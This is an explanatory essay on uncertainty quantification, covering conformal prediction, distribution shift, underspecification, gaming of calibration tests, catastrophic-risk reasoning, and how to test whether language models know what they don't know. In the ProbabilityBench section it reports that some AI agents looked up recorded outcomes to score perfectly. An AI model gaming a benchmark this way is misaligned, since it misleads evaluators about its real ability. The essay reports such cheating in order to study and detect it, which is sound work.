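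But the 90% is an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that a method with 95% coverage overall might have none for patients under 25. If those patients make up 5% of the total, the method could reach 95% by being right about everyone else.

No method can guarantee a 95% chance of covering each individual's outcome without assumptions about how the data arise, unless its intervals are uselessly wide. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. Suppose the drug can lower blood pressure by anything from 0 to 40 units, and a patient has an exact combination of age, weight and test results that nobody in the data shares. Now imagine a second world that differs only in that patients with this combination have outcomes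 spread evenly between 0 and 40. The doctor's past data would look the same in both worlds, so the method would give this patient the same interval in both. In the second world, an interval with a 95% chance of containing the outcome must cover 95% of the range on average, or 38 units, so the interval must be just as long in the real one.

A doctor could do equally well without data by answering "between 0 and 40" for a random 95% of patients and giving the rest an empty interval. If outcomes have no upper limit, the average length of the intervals is infinite. Barber used the same kind of argument in an earlier proof about intervals for true probabilities, but this one applies to the outcomes themselves.

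Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A doctor can achieve this by using 99.5% intervals for everyone. These intervals miss 0.5% of patients, and even if all of those patients were in one group containing a tenth of the population, they would make up only 5% of that group. But 99.5% intervals are usually very wide, and the researchers proved that no method can do much better.

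The goal becomes realistic when the doctor names the groups in advance, though this protects only the groups she names. For example, she can run the procedure separately for each age group if each has at least 19 past patients. With only 18, the method would need the 19th smallest of 18 gaps, which doesn't exist.

The second world in the proof is far-fetched. As with Barber's intervals, a doctor can do better by assuming that similar patients respond similarly, but she then relies on that assumption as well as the record of errors.

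### When the cases change

Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee if new patients differ systematically from old ones, a case of distribution shift. Suppose the group with an 81% error rate grows from 5% of patients to 20%. The overall error rate then rises from 5% to 17%, even though the software has not changed.

If the hospital knows how the mix of patients has changed, it can give more weight to past errors on the kinds of patient that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe versions of conformal prediction that do this. Reweighting can't help with a kind of patient who never appeared in the test. It also fails when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, for instance because a new treatment has changed who recovers.

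In *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue for adding a third category to noise and ignorance: domain uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the range of cases that the training data came from. If someone gives the X-ray software a photograph of a dog, it will still return a probability that the patient needs a cast. The usual estimates of noise and ignorance both describe that probability, not whether the picture is an X-ray.

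For an input x and an outcome y, they propose modelling both factors of:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x)

The second factor is an ordinary prediction. The first measures how plausible the input is, and for the dog it should be close to zero. (This joint distribution covers one input and its outcome, unlike the joint predictions of several outcomes discussed earlier.)

One argument against relying on p(y given x) alone is that an ensemble's estimate of its own ignorance is capped. The estimate is the disagreement among its models, which can't exceed ln M for M models. For five models the cap is 1.609, however strange the input, and they reach it only if each is certain of a different answer. Like any measure of disagreement, the estimate also misses mistakes that all five models share.

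To test this, the researchers trained five small networks on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles. They then tested the networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 pictures and 20% photographs of house numbers from SVHN, for which all ten answers are wrong. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 pictures. A filter that rejected the house numbers would therefore also have rejected many valid pictures. The networks did not consistently disagree more about house numbers than about animals and vehicles.

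The researchers also removed the most uncertain pictures step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. Disagreement was the worst guide to which pictures to remove. The estimate of noise and the probability of the top answer both did better, and the best guide was that probability multiplied by the true p(x).

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody has the true p(x). The researchers present it as an upper bound on what a perfect model of the inputs could add. They acknowledge that such models are hard to build, and cite work in which image-generating models assigned higher probability to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. They also concede that a single joint score isn't enough to tell whether the problem comes from the input, the noise or gaps in what the model has learned.

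The cap of ln M explains less than the paper suggests. With ten possible answers, disagreement can't exceed ln 10, so the ensemble's size stops being the limit once it has ten networks. If the cap had been the problem, disagreement about the house numbers would also have been close to it and well above disagreement about the ordinary photographs, but it was no higher. The networks were also weak, with about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so many valid pictures were hard for them too. Better networks might separate the two sets more clearly.

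Domain uncertainty also can't detect some kinds of shift. If a new treatment changes outcomes for the same kinds of patients, the inputs still resemble the earlier data.

Another approach is to let a model decline to answer. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016) describes a method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. Suppose a learner consults 100 experts, at least one of whom is good. If all the experts who have done well so far roughly agree, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise it abstains, finds out the right answer and marks down the experts who were wrong. Since the good expert is always among those consulted, any answer the learner gives must be close to a good one, even if the questions suddenly change. The method's weakness is that it assumes at least one expert is good. Its guarantee is also hard to extend beyond small groups of experts and simple linear models.

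Distribution shift doesn't refute the view that confidence is expected error, because the relevant error is on the inputs the model will receive. But a record of errors on other inputs doesn't measure that error.

### Equal errors, different models

Two models can have the same error in testing and very different errors in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test cases like the training data. Which model the developers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices.

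Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal the difference but not β and D separately. Two versions of the model can therefore match the same early data:

| | Version A | Version B |
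|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β, per day | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Days infectious, D | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 15% | 1.5% |

Two epidemic models can have similar errors in the first weeks of an outbreak even though one predicts ten times as many patients at the peak as the other. A health ministry comparing only those early errors would have no reason to prefer either model.

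The researchers found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

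They also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but differed clearly on a fifth. The evidence from a model of skin conditions was weaker. Its accuracy on some skin types varied more from copy to copy than its overall accuracy did, but chance could explain the variation for most of those types.

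*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found a larger effect in speech recognition. The researchers adapted one system to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, using a different random seed each time. The six versions' word error rates varied by only 0.04 percentage points on clear audiobook recordings not used in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection with more varied speakers. The version with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

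This variation is separate from the sampling error of a test. When the researchers enlarged one test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the margin of error on a measure of inequality between accents shrank to a ninth of its width, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. A team that trains one version and tests it thoroughly will know how well that version performs, but not whether another run of the same procedure would produce a much better or worse one. According to simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), this variation also means that more evidence is needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

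More data and larger models may help. Doubling the audiobook recordings to 960 hours, with more varied speakers, reduced the effect of the seed on most of the fairness measures but did not eliminate it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more similar and then diverged. Later in training, the predictions became more similar again, but only among the larger models. Even so, the predictions differed more for rare words than for common ones, and differences are most likely to go unnoticed in rare cases.

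All of these discoveries came from measuring errors, as an advocate of predictive error can point out. Pixelated photographs, a fifth camera and a new collection of voices are further tests, of the kind D'Amour and colleagues themselves recommend. But such a test can reveal a problem in advance only if someone thinks to try the new condition before the model is used in it.

### Passing a test without knowledge

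A forecaster who always gives the average frequency of rain, like the constant 30% in the earlier example, is perfectly calibrated but has to know that frequency in advance. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

No fixed forecasting rule can stay calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes an argument that defeats any forecaster whose rule is predictable. If it rained whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast of 30% would be followed by rain.

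Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who decides whether it rains each day. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, even a random one, they could announce each day's true chance of rain and be calibrated. A theorem by John von Neumann about finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss implies that the forecaster can do as well on average without knowing the strategy, by randomising in the right way. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/N, so an error of 0.1 takes at most 1,000 days.

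One such strategy tallies, for each forecast, how many more or fewer rainy days have followed it than there should have been. Suppose that forecasts of 30% have been followed by six too many rainy days, and forecasts of 40% by six too few. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 40% for tomorrow. Depending on the coin, rain will either worsen the tally for 30% or improve the one for 40%, and a dry day will do the opposite. On average the two effects nearly cancel, so the tallies grow much more slowly than the number of days, even if the forecaster has no information about tomorrow's weather.

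Randomizing forecasts reliably produces good calibration only if the outcome can't depend on the random choice. If it can, calibration can fail badly, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. This isn't a concern when forecasting rain, but it might be when forecasting a stock market.

Finer checks don't solve the problem. In a town where it rains every second day, a tester could catch a forecaster who always says 50% by examining odd and even days separately. But *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes strategies that guarantee calibration on such subsets too. More generally, Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if someone who knows the true probabilities is almost certain to pass a test that lasts a fixed number of days, an ignorant forecaster can randomise so as to be almost certain of passing it too.

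This damages calibration more than it damages predictive error. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who has noticed the pattern gets a Brier score of 0, while one who always says 50% gets 0.25, and randomising can't guarantee a low score. But a tester who demanded a score below 0.1 would also fail a forecaster who knows a coin is fair and so says 50%. The tester has to know how much noise there is before choosing the threshold.

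Sandroni's result does not apply to every test. In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed one that requires a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen. This requirement violates Dawid's prequential principle, under which only the forecasts actually issued count. Other tests assume that the true theory belongs to a limited set.

A model that deserves trust can also fail a calibration test. *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) gives an example with bell curves. A model assumes that measurements vary around an unknown mean with a variance of 1, and its prior is that the mean is probably near 0, give or take 1. It therefore predicts that half of the measurements will be negative. If the true mean is 0.5, only 31% will be, and the model looks miscalibrated although 0.5 was quite likely under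 its prior. If the true mean is 0 and the true variance is 2, the model's overall forecast is exactly right and its calibration error is zero, although every hypothesis it includes has the wrong variance. The first case is less troubling if the model can update, because a few dozen measurements would bring its estimate of the mean close to 0.5.

If records can't reliably reveal knowledge, an employer might look for the ability to acquire it. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, ask whether a contract could attract real experts and put off charlatans. No contract can do this if neither group can learn anything new. A charlatan might hold any belief that an expert might hold, so every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept.

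The answer changes if only experts can do research. Suppose a drug trial has a 75% chance of success under one theory and a 25% chance under the other. An expert can spend €100 on a pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. The employer offers €900 to anyone who will name the less likely result, but charges a €2,000 penalty if that result occurs.

| | Chance of the penalty | Expected profit |
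|---|---|---|
| Charlatan who thinks both results equally likely | 50% | −€100 |
| Expert with the same belief, after a pilot study | 37.5% | €50 |
| Charlatan who is certain that one theory is right | 25% | €400 |

(The figures for the charlatans follow from their own beliefs, which may be wrong.)

The expert and the first charlatan would make the same forecast today, but only the expert should sign the contract. Experts can expect to make at least €50 by running the study, whatever they initially believe. The contract's weakness, shown in the last row, is that it attracts a charlatan who is sure of himself. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan regardless of his beliefs. The employer must also know roughly what research costs and how much it helps, and the proof assumes that people care only about their average profit.

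Whitmeyer and Zhang cite some evidence that the ability to learn matters in practice. In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, people who revised their forecasts more often became more accurate over time. How often people revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, so no one could have identified the frequent revisers from their early records.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

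Some events have no useful record. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, critics asked whether its collisions might destroy the Earth. Even if the risk were 26% a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 5% (0.74¹⁰), so ten safe years alone would not rule out a risk that high. If a disaster did happen, nobody would survive to record the error. Physicists had to rely on calculations rather than a record of past errors.

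Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would barely change a published risk of 10%.

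A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though they have every reason to be careful. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider used about 30 steps to put one risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

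Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

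The weakest number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be, even though the answer is proportional to it. If the risk were only one in a billion even with a flawed argument, the published figure would be right, but they reply that such a low value needs its own argument. Extra uncertainty could lower a risk near 50% as easily as raise it, but when a published figure is one in a billion, nearly any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a risk from black holes at the Geneva collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is vastly smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning.

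Ord and colleagues say the argument doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They see no plausible mechanism by which it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out.

The record of such collisions in nature is much longer than the colliders' record, but it has gaps too. High-energy particles from space have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, which a defender of predictive error could cite as evidence of safety. But debris from those collisions moves fast, while a collider could produce slow debris that would have more time to do harm. This is a form of distribution shift. The Earth's survival is also weak evidence, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The American collider had been running for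 five years when two researchers noticed that its safety analysis overlooked this problem. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

Independent arguments help more than a longer calculation. The later analysis of black holes at the Geneva collider gave three reasons for thinking them harmless, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed. If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a model of catastrophes by its predictive error on smaller accidents, since such a model often implies how frequent these should be, and they happen often enough to count.

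## How should one judge whether a language model knows what it does not know?

A language model's wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. To judge whether the model can recognise what it does not know, a tester can measure its accuracy, calibration, discrimination and abstention. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is whether its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Abstention is whether it declines to answer when it would probably be wrong.

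Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets the same six right. They have the same accuracy, but attach different levels of confidence to their answers:

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% for all | 60% for all | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | Yes | 0.71 | 0.20 |
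| Model C | 99% for all | 98% for all | No | 1.00 | 0.38 |

(Discrimination is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.)

Model A is calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, so a user can't tell which four answers are wrong. Model C is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but all the answers it gives with at least 99% confidence are right. A user who noticed this could keep those answers and reject the rest. Recalibration could therefore repair Model C, but it can't help Model A.

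Abstention needs its own test because a model may not act on its confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero. A model that answers all ten questions scores 2. Model B would score 3 if it answered only when its confidence was 80%, and Model C would score 6 if it answered only at 99%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives more extreme examples of what calibration misses. A model that always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong, and has the worst possible calibration error if it is always right.

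### High confidence on easy and hard questions

A recent model's confidence can look well calibrated on one test and not on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence in every answer between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. On a separate quiz about reading charts, its confidence averaged 97.9 and it was right 97.1% of the time.

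The model's confidence did not fall at all when its accuracy fell by 14 points, though it would have seemed almost exactly right from the quiz alone. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate on the quiz but somewhat underconfident, with an average confidence of 89.3. Its confidence varied more on the documents.

The test is small, and Sánchez reports that several of its conclusions depend on how the automatic grader treated the answers. But it does suggest that how the model reached its answer is another source of evidence. In a harder version, where the folder also contained irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol was right 87.8% of the time when it finished searching within its budget, but only 44.0% when the budget ran out and it had to answer.

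### One right answer or several

Whether error measures a model's ignorance depends largely on how many right answers the question has. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) compares two medical questions. Asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one right answer, insulin, while asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas.

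For the hormone question, a perfect forecaster would assign insulin a probability of 100%, so the noise floor is zero. If a model assigns insulin 50%, its log loss is 0.693, and all of that loss comes from the model's ignorance, so the defender of predictive error is right about questions like this one.

When a question has one right answer, the variety in a model's answers is also informative. A tester can measure this variety by asking the question many times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups, known as semantic entropy. If no answer has more than half of the model's probability, neither does the right one, so the excess loss is at least 0.693 nats.

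Consistent answers are less conclusive. Suppose a model's average log loss is 0.1, and on 80% of questions it gives one answer a probability of at least 95%. When that answer is wrong, the loss is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3, so such mistakes can occur on at most 0.1/3 = 3.3% of all questions, or about 4% of the confident ones. Tomov and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The second depends on the average loss, so a tester needs a record of the model's errors before trusting its consistency. Even then, consistency doesn't show which confident answers are wrong. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a 2026 position paper, argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, and so miss wrong answers that the model gives every time.

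These guarantees fail when several answers are right. A model that splits its answers evenly between two drugs may match the true distribution exactly, or it may be confusing a suitable drug with an unsuitable one. Its probabilities are the same in both cases, as with the X-rays. Disagreement within an ensemble can mislead in the opposite way from before. Two models that are each certain of a different drug disagree completely, but their average is exactly right if the true split is even.

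To test this, the researchers needed questions with a known distribution of right answers. They took 3,021 questions from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated each distribution from how often English Wikipedia mentions the relevant facts. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They then checked how often each measure of uncertainty correctly ranked pairs of questions by the model's excess loss. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges below cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters:

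| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | Questions from MAQA | Questions from AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The scores fell further as the noise increased, and on the most ambiguous questions many of the measures ranked models' ignorance backwards.

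However, this definition of ignorance is debatable, because some of what it counts as ignorance is only a failure to give right answers in the same proportions as Wikipedia. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time has an excess loss of 0.89 against the Wikipedia figures, even though "Elsa" is always an acceptable answer. This is higher than the 0.693 of a model that splits its answers evenly between insulin and another hormone.

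*MAQA* (2024) found that measures of uncertainty lost more of their ability to identify errors on questions with several right answers than on ambiguously worded ones. Most ambiguously worded questions still call for a single answer. A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for all the right answers, because only the complete list is then fully correct.

### Does knowing about the ambiguity help?

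In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) avoided the problem with "Elsa" by accepting any valid answer as correct. They trained small networks to predict a language model's errors from six measures of its uncertainty, and then added information about whether each question was ambiguous. They tried this with five language models and three sets of questions.

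For example, the question "How many levels are there in the video game Pac-Man?" is ambiguous. The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. A network that used only semantic entropy predicted a 73.8% chance of error because the answers varied. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity reduced the predicted chance to almost zero.

The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-14B. The score measures how well the predictions identify which answers to reject, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

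| Measure and questions | Uncertainty alone | With true ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| All six measures, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six measures, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Adding ambiguity helped substantially when the network had a single measure, but only a little when it already had all six. Oddly, predicted ambiguity often worked better than the true labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The predictions may instead contain other clues about errors, in which case ambiguity accounts for only part of the improvement.

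Ambiguity was hard to predict. On AmbigQA, the predictions ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one about 69% to 73% of the time, and on TriviaQA only about 62% of the time. The estimated chance of ambiguity was 53% for the Pac-Man question and 44% for a question about how many lines a sonnet has, though the answer is always 14. The researchers also chose their networks' settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final scores, which may have inflated those scores.

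### Building questions with a known noise floor

Testers who can't measure the noise in real questions can invent questions whose noise they can calculate. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds, in which a model has to predict whether a journal will accept a paper, whether an AI system has leaked a secret or whether a company will default on its debts. In each world, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of facts, but the model reads a memo that omits some of them. Averaging over the missing facts gives the exact probability of the outcome. For one company, whose memo describes strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, the chance of default is 12.3%.

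Because the tester knows the true probability, they can calculate a model's excess loss directly. If a model gave that company a 30% chance of default, its excess loss would be 0.123 × ln(0.123/0.3) + 0.877 × ln(0.877/0.7) = 0.088, whether or not the company defaulted. The researchers compared 16 models, giving them 25 memos with known outcomes to learn from in each case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest excess loss on the journal decisions, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks.

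The benchmark also exposes cheating that improves scores based on ordinary error. Some AI agents looked up the recorded outcomes and achieved perfect accuracy, which is impossible for an honest forecaster when the outcomes are noisy. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy was below the best that anyone could achieve from the memos.

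These worlds test how well a model learns from a few examples and handles missing information, but not whether it can recognise gaps in what it learned, such as a birthday that never appeared in the training data.

### Asking again after showing an answer

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues at Harvard (2024) tried to separate noise from ignorance in ordinary text, one word at a time. In one of their examples, a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland but gives "Finland" a probability of only 5%. The low figure is a warning, because there is one right answer (Sweden). In the other, the model writes that Sweden has beautiful lakes and gives "lakes" 5%. Nothing is wrong there, because "landscapes" or "cities" would also have fitted.

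One study compared a small language model with a larger one to label words as knowable or not. If the small model was uncertain about the next word and the larger one was almost sure of it, the study counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. It then trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the small model's internal activity. The classifier was almost perfect on Wikipedia articles and also worked well on computer code and foreign-language text without further training.

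The labels depend on what the larger model knows, so if neither model knows a fact, the method treats it as unknowable. The researchers also said their classifiers missed too many cases on realistic text to be practical. Tomov and colleagues later had much less success with internal activity, as their table shows, but they were predicting a different quantity, the excess loss on whole answers.

The Harvard researchers also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They put a possible completion into the prompt and had the model complete the same sentence again. A model that doesn't know where Vänern is might at first give Sweden and Norway 40% each, then give 90% to whichever one it sees in the prompt. For "Sweden has beautiful…", seeing "landscapes" should change the probabilities much less. This test identified the knowable words with a score of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for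 the model's ordinary entropy, where 0.5 is chance. It failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt.

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues developed a similar method for whole answers, which uses mutual information to measure how strongly an answer in the prompt affects the next one. Suppose a model gives Sweden and Norway 50% each, but 90% of the time repeats whichever one is in the prompt. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. It would be zero if the answer in the prompt had no effect.

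Both methods resemble pair prediction, but in pair prediction both answers come from the world, and a tester can count how often they agree. In these methods the first answer is the model's own guess, and nobody checks the second against anything. Both methods assume that a model changes its answer if and only if it is ignorant. This assumption fails for a model that copies from its prompt and for one that has firmly learned something false.

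The method was designed to handle questions with several answers, but it has done poorly in later tests. Tomov and colleagues found that it scored 0.53 to 0.60 on the MAQA questions, about the same as semantic entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, where its score for identifying errors was 0.014, close to random.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even a model that could recognise when it doesn't know an answer might have no incentive to say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know someone's birthday does better to guess, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday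 and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They trace such errors back to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate text. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it is calibrated when it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated model at this stage will produce false facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because many facts appearing only once imply that many others never appeared.

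Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers choose between models using benchmarks that mostly count right answers. The 2026 version of the paper illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
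| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

o4-mini looks better in the first comparison if we judge by accuracy alone, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini was declining to answer the right questions. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 43% right. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9%. (This assumes that its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same.)

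Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and a right one earns 1, a model with a chance p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) points on average by answering. This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), so with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, 75% and 90% respectively.

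One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers conflict. When tested on Gemini 3 Pro without a stated scoring rule, this method lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same method raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

### Do models respond to the stakes?

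The four leading models in that study, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. They still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was too low to justify the risk.

Abstaining more often doesn't prove that a model is following a stated confidence threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should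 have increased it.

Without the extra line, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often. The models also made some inconsistent decisions, such as declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a high one. For one version, up to 40% of the questions had decisions that no model with fixed beliefs could make while following the rule.

A model might fail this test because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To check, Moon supplied that chance in the prompt. A model told that an answer has an 80% chance of being right should give it when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037, so they failed to apply the rule even when they were given the probability.

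Ordinary software can instead decide whether to give the model's answer. The software asks the model whether its answer is correct, uses past questions to convert the response into a probability, and withholds the answer if the probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never lead to more answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method beat the "I abstain" instruction when the past questions were of the same kind as the new ones. But at 75%, it did worse than that instruction when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, an example of distribution shift.

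Moon recommends that testers report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. A model that declined 91% of questions at random would look cautious if testers reported only how often it abstained.

### Uncertainty in conversation

In all these tests the question is fixed, but in a conversation a model can ask the user what they mean. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that dividing uncertainty into noise and ignorance therefore doesn't suit AI agents. The uncertainty in an ambiguous question looks like noise, but an agent can reduce it by asking for clarification. What looks like ignorance may also prove impossible to reduce, if the agent searches for the answer and finds that the available information can't settle it.

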